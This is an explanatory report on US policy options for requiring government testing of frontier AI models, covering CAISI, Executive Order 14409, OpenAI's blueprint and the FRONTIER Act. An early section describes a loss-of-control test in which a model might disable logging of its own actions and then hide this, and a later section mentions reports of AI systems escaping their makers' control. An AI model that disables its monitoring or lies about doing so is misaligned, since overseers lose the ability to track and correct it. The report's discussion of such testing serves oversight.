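# Requiring dangerous-capability tests and information sharing for frontier AI: how the US Executive Office of the President would plan it

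## What would be tested, what would be shared, and who would plan it

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, such as breaking into a power grid or making a nerve agent. No US federal statute requires them to let the government test the models too, but at least five do so voluntarily under agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Since the spring of 2026, officials, companies and members of Congress have been arguing about whether to make government testing mandatory. If the President decided to require it, much of the planning would fall to his own staff bodies, the Executive Office of the President, which can coordinate many agencies but has almost no power to compel companies.

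### Frontier models and dangerous-capability tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The set of frontier models changes every few months, so a rule needs a firmer way to specify which models it covers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses a narrower class, the "covered frontier model". Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong to this class using a classified test of cyber skill, so a model that was excellent at chemistry but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

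A dangerous-capability test evaluates whether a model can materially help cause severe harm, for example by cyberattack, by biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or by acting outside human control. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, and determined users sometimes get around the refusal. Testers want to measure what a model can do even when it would normally refuse, so developers frequently give the government versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

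Tests of hacking ability can closely resemble real hacking, and their results are hard to dispute because an exploit either works or it doesn't. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's makers never intended, up to taking over the machine. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, set two models from the developer Anthropic to work on the same flaws in the Firefox browser, which the browser's makers had already fixed in the next version. The older model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. The newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times.

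Nobody can test for biological weapons that way, so testers look for "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. They could take people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model, set everyone the same harmless procedure and compare how far the two halves get. Written questions are cheaper. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. The questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same process could make a good material or a bad one. Scale tried DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, the best about two thirds of the time, and they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The results are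 evidence about what models know and whether they refuse, but a question set cannot show whether a novice could act on the answers at a laboratory bench.

Loss-of-control tests are the hardest to define because they concern what a model does unasked as well as what it can do. In a simple test, the tester might give the model a dull job inside a sealed network and let it work as an agent, taking actions on a computer by itself. The tester also gives the model access to a setting that turns off the recording of its actions, which would make the job a little easier. The tester then checks whether the model changes the setting and, if it does, whether it admits this when asked.

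### Notice, access, evaluation and approval

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in May. The government might want four different things from the company in between.

The company could notify the government that the model exists and perhaps hand over its own test results, which would cover only what the company chose to measure. Or it could give officials access to use the model themselves, possibly with the safeguards off, though they may be too busy to do anything with it. An evaluation happens only when somebody, whether an agency or an outside auditor, runs tests and writes down the findings. The company could still release the model in May however bad those findings were. Of the four acts, only approval requires the company to wait for permission before release.

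These four are easy to confuse. In May 2026 Axios had to correct its story *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests, but the reporters had first written that the government would run independent ones. CAISI's agreements provide for access and evaluation. Order 14409 provides for voluntary access and expressly disclaims any approval requirement. "Vetting" and "review", both common in press coverage, could mean almost any of the four, and the quickest way to tell which is meant is to ask whether the company may release the model anyway.

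Information moves in more than one direction under all of these arrangements. Developers might have to supply test results or answer questions about a model's architecture and training data. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that even companies that volunteer may be exposed in this way. Government testers send their findings back so that the developer can fix problems. Some outsiders also need to know, above all the people who maintain software in which a model has found a flaw, but disclosing an unpatched flaw too widely is dangerous. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, maintainers had yet to patch more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. For a number of those flaws, Carlini and colleagues therefore released only a cryptographic hash, which reveals nothing about a document but lets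 its owner prove later that they already had it.

### The Executive Office of the President

The Executive Office is a group of federal agencies that serve the President directly. *The Executive Office of the President* (Relyea, 2008) traces the office's creation in 1939 to Franklin Roosevelt's trouble coordinating his own government. Roosevelt had first tried large councils of cabinet members and agency heads. One had 24 members and was too cumbersome for useful discussion, and he eventually admitted that its successor had grown too big to get much work done. The alternative was a stronger personal staff. Presidents have created some of the Executive Office's units and Congress has created others. How long a unit lasts depends largely on how useful the sitting President finds it.

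Four of its parts matter for testing AI:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) helps the President prepare the federal budget. Under Roosevelt's 1939 order it also clears agencies' advice on proposed legislation and handles drafts of executive orders. A Commerce Department bill on AI testing would pass through it, and so would the request for money to pay the testers.
- The National Security Council staff, under the President's national security adviser, brings the defence and intelligence agencies into the discussion.
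- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose director is Michael Kratsios, gives scientific advice.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, coordinates policy on computer security.

President Trump added another body in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). It is a four-member team under Jay Clayton, created to coordinate the federal government's AI efforts, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

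These offices advise and coordinate but seldom regulate anyone. Roosevelt's order even barred the President's administrative assistants from standing between him and the head of any department, according to the codified text at the National Archives. An executive order does not give the offices regulatory power, because it is an instruction from the President to officials. Order 14409 ends with the usual clause that agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations," so officials must work with the powers and money Congress has already given them.

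For a company to have a binding duty, Congress must first pass a statute that gives an agency a power, such as demanding information or restricting exports. The President tells the agency how he wants it to use that power. The agency then issues a rule or an order to the company, which may challenge it in court. The Executive Office can speed this up, settle disputes between agencies and write the first draft of a bill, but it cannot pass the missing statute itself.

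### CAISI

The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the task of developing standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, especially the most advanced ones. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute its present role and dropped "safety" from its name. Under his plan, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

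CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, through which other agencies contribute experts and laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's initial subjects in November 2024, including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Loss of control is not named in that list or in Lutnick's. Both lists are open-ended, so CAISI could take the subject up, but the omission looks odder now than it did in 2024. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

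Also in September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some have yet to do so, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the relevant agreements and orders use the older abbreviation. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. The move matters more to a planner than the new name, because it would make the office that tests less separate from the staff who coordinate.

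### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that over the preceding weeks it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

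Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

The announcement was awkward for a government with no testing requirement in place, for two reasons. First, the model's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without Anthropic training it to hack. A developer's stated purpose for a model is therefore a poor guide to what it will be able to do. Second, Anthropic's decision to hold the model back did not bind other developers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the model's capabilities within about a month.

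Until then, the administration had been moving in the opposite direction. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won by building and not by "hand-wringing about safety." After the Mythos announcement, the National Cyber Director's office called in technology and security companies. By the first week of May 2026, the White House was weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to each model but no power to block its release. The cyber office was also discussing having the Pentagon lead safety testing of models before federal, state and local governments used them.

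On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Around the same time the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, although there was no rule requiring its approval. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the opposition to national security and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and its other users.

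It is unclear how much of this was due to Mythos. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on models that developers had not released, and one of Axios's sources said the Pentagon scheme was also in the works before Mythos. In those weeks the White House became more willing to endorse testing publicly, but only within limits. A rejected May draft of the President's order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order that Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days, for companies that choose to take part. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but have not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing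 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Three designs

One option is to keep the voluntary agreements and improve them. Developers would still give access by choice, on terms they negotiate, and could stop giving it.

Another is required evaluation, a legal duty to submit a model for testing. This duty alone would not let the government stop a release, but officials would know about the model beforehand.

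The strictest design is a release condition, which bars a company from deploying a model until a requirement is met. The requirement could be that someone has tested the model, that the model has passed, or that an official has approved it. The choice matters because, if testing alone is enough, a company could deploy a model that failed every test.

People who favour different designs disagree about how much existing statutes let the President do, and what a new statute could require before the courts objected. They also disagree about which agencies have the staff and independence to run the tests, and whether the tests are good enough yet to base a legal duty on. Another disagreement is over who must share what information with whom, which is a delicate matter when the information may be a list of unpatched vulnerabilities in widely used software.

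## The case for voluntary agreements

The government already tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which it arranged quickly and without a new law or agency rule. The agreements of May 2026 came four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With them, every major US frontier developer was taking part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

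The voluntary agreements also give fairly deep access. CAISI can assess a model before and after release, and the agreements provide for research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A statute could require the same things, but its drafters would have to define "access" in advance, and a company that resented the duty could supply only what the definition covered. Testers sometimes need more than the model, such as an engineer who can explain why it behaves oddly in a particular test, and a willing company is probably more likely to provide one.

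The administration's own argument is mostly about growth. The opening of Order 14409 credits America's lead in AI to its industry and to the government's refusal to burden that industry with regulation. The order makes collaboration with companies official policy. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance was still defending that approach in late September.

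### A short testing window

In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, set out how voluntary testing could lead to better defences. Their starting point is that developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the people who will have to defend against it. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person about 20 hours. A large bank might cope with attackers who had such a model, but a small charity or a county election office might not.

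Under their plan, a developer whose model has materially new capabilities gives it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release, but needs no one's approval to release it. If CAISI's tests show that the model would endanger important systems, CAISI tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps others defend their networks. CISA's director then decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the legal condition for spending from an existing emergency fund. The money can pay for vulnerability assessments, threat hunting and network protection at public bodies and private firms.

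Ball and Frazier call the companies' consent the biggest "if" in the plan. They think companies would agree, mainly to avoid blame. A company that releases a strong hacking model days before an election, without letting the government look first, could be accused of helping someone tamper with the result. Developers would also prefer a short window with a fixed end to a mandatory regime, and volunteering is the most likely way to prevent such a regime. Ball and Frazier doubt that the President could lawfully impose one anyway. In return for the companies' cooperation, they want CISA to guard what it learns about a model as carefully as it guards reports from private security researchers.

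The plan suits cyber risks because defenders can use three weeks' notice to patch software and watch their networks. If a model proved good at helping novices make a pathogen, hospitals could do very little in that time, and the most effective response would probably be to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. Voluntary testing leaves both decisions to the company. The funding trigger is also a weak point. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a dangerous model would likely qualify as a significant incident, but the word "specific" fits poorly, since a release makes many attacks somewhat more likely without making any particular one identifiable.

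### Why a checkpoint might be misused

Speed and convenience would matter less if a mandatory system were clearly safer. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that it would create its own danger, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand almost anything in return. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) responds to reports that the White House might require an interagency review before release. The government might first require proof that the model won't help someone build a cyber weapon. A later administration could demand proof that the model produces nothing officials consider harmful, or an explanation of why it disagrees with federal policy.

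Loesel's example is China, where the government began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it extended the system to public generative AI services, which had to undergo a security assessment and register before deployment. Loesel says officials had designed this as a light requirement, but regulators turned it into a licence by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics.

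The comparison is useful, but it proves less than Loesel wants. American companies can sue the government and often win, and a court would closely scrutinize an official who held up a model because of the political content of its answers. China's regulators faced no such obstacle. Still, the Chinese system began as registration, which is closer to notice than to approval. If Loesel is right about how it grew, his warning applies to a simple duty to submit models for testing as well as to a formal licence. Anyone who proposes such a duty needs to explain what would stop officials from adding conditions later.

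Loesel's preferred alternative is to keep using CAISI, where companies can withdraw if officials start asking for the wrong things. The ability to withdraw is the main protection a voluntary system offers against abuse, but it only works if companies can use it without being punished.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 adopted the voluntary approach, but with different agencies in the lead. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of cyber skill and a voluntary framework for developers.

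Under the text in the Federal Register, a company can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without being told what the threshold is.

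If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its intellectual property and limit disclosure. The company and the government also choose "trusted partners" together. These are outside organisations that receive the model early to help them strengthen critical infrastructure. The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models.

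The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", but much of the press reported them as a period before public release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026), for example, described them as time for the government to assess models before they came out. J. Benton Heath pointed out the difference in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*.

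The difference can add weeks or months. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March, submits it that day, and wants partners to have it for 30 days before everyone else. If the government uses its full 30 days, the partners get the model on 31 March and the public on 30 April. Under the rejected May draft, which allowed the government 90 days, the partners would have waited until 30 May and the public until 29 June. The 30 days for partners is an assumption, because the order sets no length for that stage. Heath notes that the government and a developer might never decide to release a model broadly.

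According to press accounts that Heath cites, the cut from 90 days to 30 was critical to winning over sceptical companies. A developer held back for 90 days could have lost its entire lead over a rival that had not volunteered, since OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview's capabilities within about a month.

The benchmark encouraged some people who want stronger oversight. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order rules out an "FDA for AI" but starts to build something a mandatory regime would need, a government measure of when a model has become dangerous. This can also worry opponents of licensing. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, praised the rejection of licensing but worried about the government's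 growing role in identifying frontier models and selecting partners.

The disclaimer is also narrow, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 of the order preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and neither section stops an official from calling a company and asking it to wait.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request of that kind within the month, before the framework existed. It had planned to launch its model GPT-5.6 with open access on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the change "bad news" on social media and promising general availability as soon as possible. On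 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

A supporter of voluntary testing could reasonably point out that the public got the model after a delay of 12 days, well short of the 30 days described in the order for government access alone. A formal licensing agency would be unlikely to move that fast in its first month.

On the other hand, a company that waits for the government's go-ahead is waiting for approval, even if the arrangement is called voluntary. Nobody published a reason for the limit, a deadline for lifting it or a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects that officials exercised discretion without any visible rules. She points out that the episode left open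 when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends.

### The unpublished framework

The framework might have supplied those rules. Officials finished it on 1 August, 60 days after Trump signed the order. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this two days later without giving details, and that the White House arranged to discuss the framework with industry the next day. Under the framework, the government invites companies to have their models tested for offensive hacking ability, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House then decided to keep the document secret.

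Several groups have pressed for disclosure. In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for information about the framework, its legal authority and the participating companies, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, OSTP and the Commerce and Treasury Departments under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. It also sought a preliminary injunction, a court order issued before the case is fully decided. In a coalition letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) thanked Trump for his efforts on AI and asked him to publish the framework.

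In mid-October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Allen says it applies to models whose code the developers keep private. If so, it would not cover a model that anyone can download, even one that is very good at hacking.

There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark's questions secret. If officials published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills the NSA worries about most. These reasons don't justify hiding the time limits or the criteria for choosing partners. De Mooy compares the situation to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a rule but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests publishing the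 categories of capability that trigger a review, so that developers can predict before a training run ends whether the rules will apply.

Secrecy is especially damaging to a voluntary scheme because companies cannot easily volunteer for terms they have never seen, as with a start-up that was not invited to the August meeting. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models by early August, and the government had published no criteria for approval. She also cites a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. Ball and Frazier had wanted CAISI to base its conclusions on publicly disclosed evaluations, which would have let outsiders judge whether a warning was justified.

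### The White House Accord

The administration added a second voluntary scheme on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes these promises as "morally binding" and reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police.

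The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed some with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December, and the White House announced them that evening. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the dates:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
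|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls, including ones to stop models getting into systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic company standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

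A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do that work or what independence means. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so stricter rules about who may perform one could bring her firm business. But the gap she describes is real. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and publish a favourable answer.

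These audits would not replace government testing even if they were excellent, because the deadlines concern a company's own team, auditor and board, and none of them requires the company to give CAISI a model. The two schemes also cover different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the companies whose testing agreements the Commerce Department announced in 2024 and in May 2026. A law could impose the same duties on every developer above some threshold, whereas voluntary agreements cover only the developers that choose to sign them.

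### Voluntary in name only?

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the summer of 2026 turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Conner concludes that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic and that every other developer would too. By then, some executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report described in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

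Conner and Loesel have similar worries about abuse, although Conner wants Congress to act and Loesel wants the matter left to CAISI. Conner imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or delaying a model to help a competitor in which the President's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but secret criteria would make them hard to detect.

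Heath, writing in Just Security, questions the word "voluntary" for another reason, arguing that the leading companies may cooperate because they benefit. They have bet billions of dollars on AI and would like protection from rivals. A framework they help design lets them call themselves trusted partners and control who else gets early access to the best models. His evidence includes OpenAI's warm reaction to the order. The company published its own policy paper on the day Trump signed it, and one of its executives told Politico that OpenAI would push for mandatory evaluations.

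Conner and Heath can't both be entirely right about OpenAI. If the company wanted government evaluation anyway, it didn't need a threat to accept it. Altman's "bad news" suggests he disliked this particular delay, but nobody has produced a message in which an official threatened him. The sequence of events makes pressure plausible but does not prove it.

Defenders of voluntary testing can also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving CAISI models since 2024, so fear of the June export controls cannot explain why they started. The Commerce Department's power over exports came from existing laws, and a new statute requiring tests would leave that power in place unless Congress also limited it. Companies could then have a legal duty to be tested and still face the same informal pressure. On this view, the right response to the June controls is to restrain the use of export controls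 and leave the testing agreements alone.

That answer works for the CAISI agreements but not for GPT-5.6. If officials ask a company to hold back a model and it feels unable to refuse, it has still formally agreed, so it has no decision to appeal and no statement of reasons to dispute. Loesel feared that a mandatory review would let officials extract concessions from companies waiting to release their products. The administration gained much of that leverage without a mandatory review, and the voluntary label made it harder to challenge.

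The White House could fix much of this without Congress. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model by default, and a written explanation whenever the government wants more time. Officials who still wanted to restrict the model would have to name the law that allowed it. The President could adopt all of that in a page or two, and companies would know far better what they were volunteering for. They would still depend on his goodwill, because Order 14409 expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government, and a new order in the usual form would not either.

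## The case for required evaluation and audits without a power to block release

Congress could require testing by law and still let each developer decide whether to release its model. Every developer above some threshold would have to give testers or auditors access and publish their findings.

The best argument for this design is that it gives the public evidence without giving the government a veto. Under the voluntary agreements, a developer can decline to take part, and CAISI can keep its findings to itself. If findings are published, others can use them. For example, a bank can decide how fast to patch its systems, and a rival developer can fix the same weakness in its own model. If a company ignores a warning and somebody gets hurt, the victim's lawyer can try to show the warning to a jury. Officials also have less to bargain with because they can't withhold permission to release a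 model. This addresses much of Loesel's worry about checkpoints, but not all of it, because his Chinese example began as a registration duty.

Testing errors also do less harm under this design. If CAISI wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous, the developer gets bad publicity and can publish a rebuttal, whereas under an approval system it might lose months of sales. But a developer can also release a model despite an accurate warning. Supporters have to believe that publicity, lawsuits and worried customers will usually prevent this.

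Some people who dislike licensing accept the trade. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the plan for a short voluntary testing window, called OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing reasonable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball found it reasonable because a civilian agency would do the work, mostly without classification. He thought the secrecy of Order 14409 was more likely to turn testing into a licence.

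### OpenAI's blueprint

Ball was praising OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page outline for federal legislation dated 2 June. It starts with a permanent legal basis, more money and faster hiring for CAISI. The duty to be tested would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI doesn't say who would decide that CAISI was ready, so if Congress copied the wording, the duty might never take effect.

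Once it started, developers would have to submit "the most capable frontier models" to CAISI before public release. OpenAI gives no threshold, so Congress would have to set one and decide how much a model must change before it needs a new evaluation. The second decision matters a good deal to a company that updates its products every few weeks.

CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the developer's planned deployment would be. It could then recommend mitigations, such as restricting the model's hacking abilities to verified security researchers. The developer could refuse, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

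The statute would set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from running a frontier system on government devices unless it has undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". For sensitive work, agencies also could not buy products that rely on unevaluated models. This is the closest the blueprint comes to a sanction for skipping the test. But the deadline rule lets a developer release a model that CAISI ran out of time to evaluate. Unless somebody else's evaluation counts as "recognized", the developer could sell that model to everyone except the government. A company with large federal contracts would therefore have a reason to wait for CAISI, but one that sells mainly to consumers would have very little.

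A test before public release also comes too late for some risks, because developers use their strongest models internally first. OpenAI therefore proposes periodic assessments by private organisations that CAISI has certified. These would focus first on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. OpenAI reports early signs of this in current systems and acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. It also proposes yearly independent audits of the largest developers and a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks.

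### How far the duty would bind

Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, reviews the blueprint provision by provision. Khan's main objection is that the duty would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. The evaluator can't stop a release, and the developer can proceed if the evaluator misses the deadline.

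Suppose the statute allows 30 days for evaluation, CAISI has enough staff to evaluate two models in that time, and four developers submit models in the same week. Two of the models could legally reach the public with no government evaluation. The busiest weeks are likely to come when developers are racing each other, which is also when a second evaluation would be most useful. A company could even try to avoid evaluation by submitting its model just after a rival's, though it couldn't be sure which one CAISI would test first.

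Khan suggests two changes. Congress could tie CAISI's funding to the number of models it has to evaluate, or it could require a fixed-length extension, instead of permitting release, if CAISI misses its deadline. An extension would give officials a small power to delay release, but that power would be much weaker than a veto if the statute allowed only one extension per model. It seems worth accepting to make sure the evaluation happens.

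She also objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate and mitigate, the whistleblower protections and the liability provision all depend on the term. The blueprint also assumes there will be tests for recursive self-improvement and loss of control. No agreed tests exist, so CAISI would have to develop them with the companies it was measuring, which would give those companies influence over what counts as dangerous. She argues that disclosure beforehand and liability afterwards are both weak protections against the worst accidents, because neither stops the release and damages can't reverse a harm such as an epidemic.

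Mowshowitz is less worried about the lack of a veto. If a test result were alarming enough, he expects the national security agencies to step in with or without specific authority, and the developers to cooperate. He is probably right, but this weakens the case for the design. It withholds a veto to avoid a political gatekeeper, yet an administration that already makes informal requests, as it did over GPT-5.6, would now have official test results to support them. A duty to be tested therefore needs a companion rule, which OpenAI did not propose, limiting what officials can do with the results outside the statute.

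### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most developed bill with this design, the FRONTIER Act, does contain such a rule. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

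The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier includes the duties of the one below it. A developer counts its affiliates' money as well as its own.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the bill adds at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
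| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization, a private auditor that the government has licensed |

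In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin defends the spending tests as a way to spare start-ups, which they largely do. A firm that builds an app on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, and a small laboratory that trained one huge model would only have to submit reports.

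A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This is a flaw because training methods get more efficient, so a developer may eventually build a very dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Only Congress could then bring that model under the bill. The NSA's classified test under Order 14409 avoids this problem because it measures a model's skill directly, though only its skill at hacking.

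### Frameworks, rules and penalties

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model's weights and responds to incidents. Breaking the framework would violate federal law, which gives the developer a reason to promise as little as possible in it. To counter this, the bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements.

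One of three sets of regulations due within 180 days of enactment would cover those requirements. Another would govern the licensing and oversight of verification organizations, and the third would define how big a change to a model or a framework must be to trigger new duties. All three must go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's objections before finishing it. The 180-day deadline is very tight for a new office with no staff.

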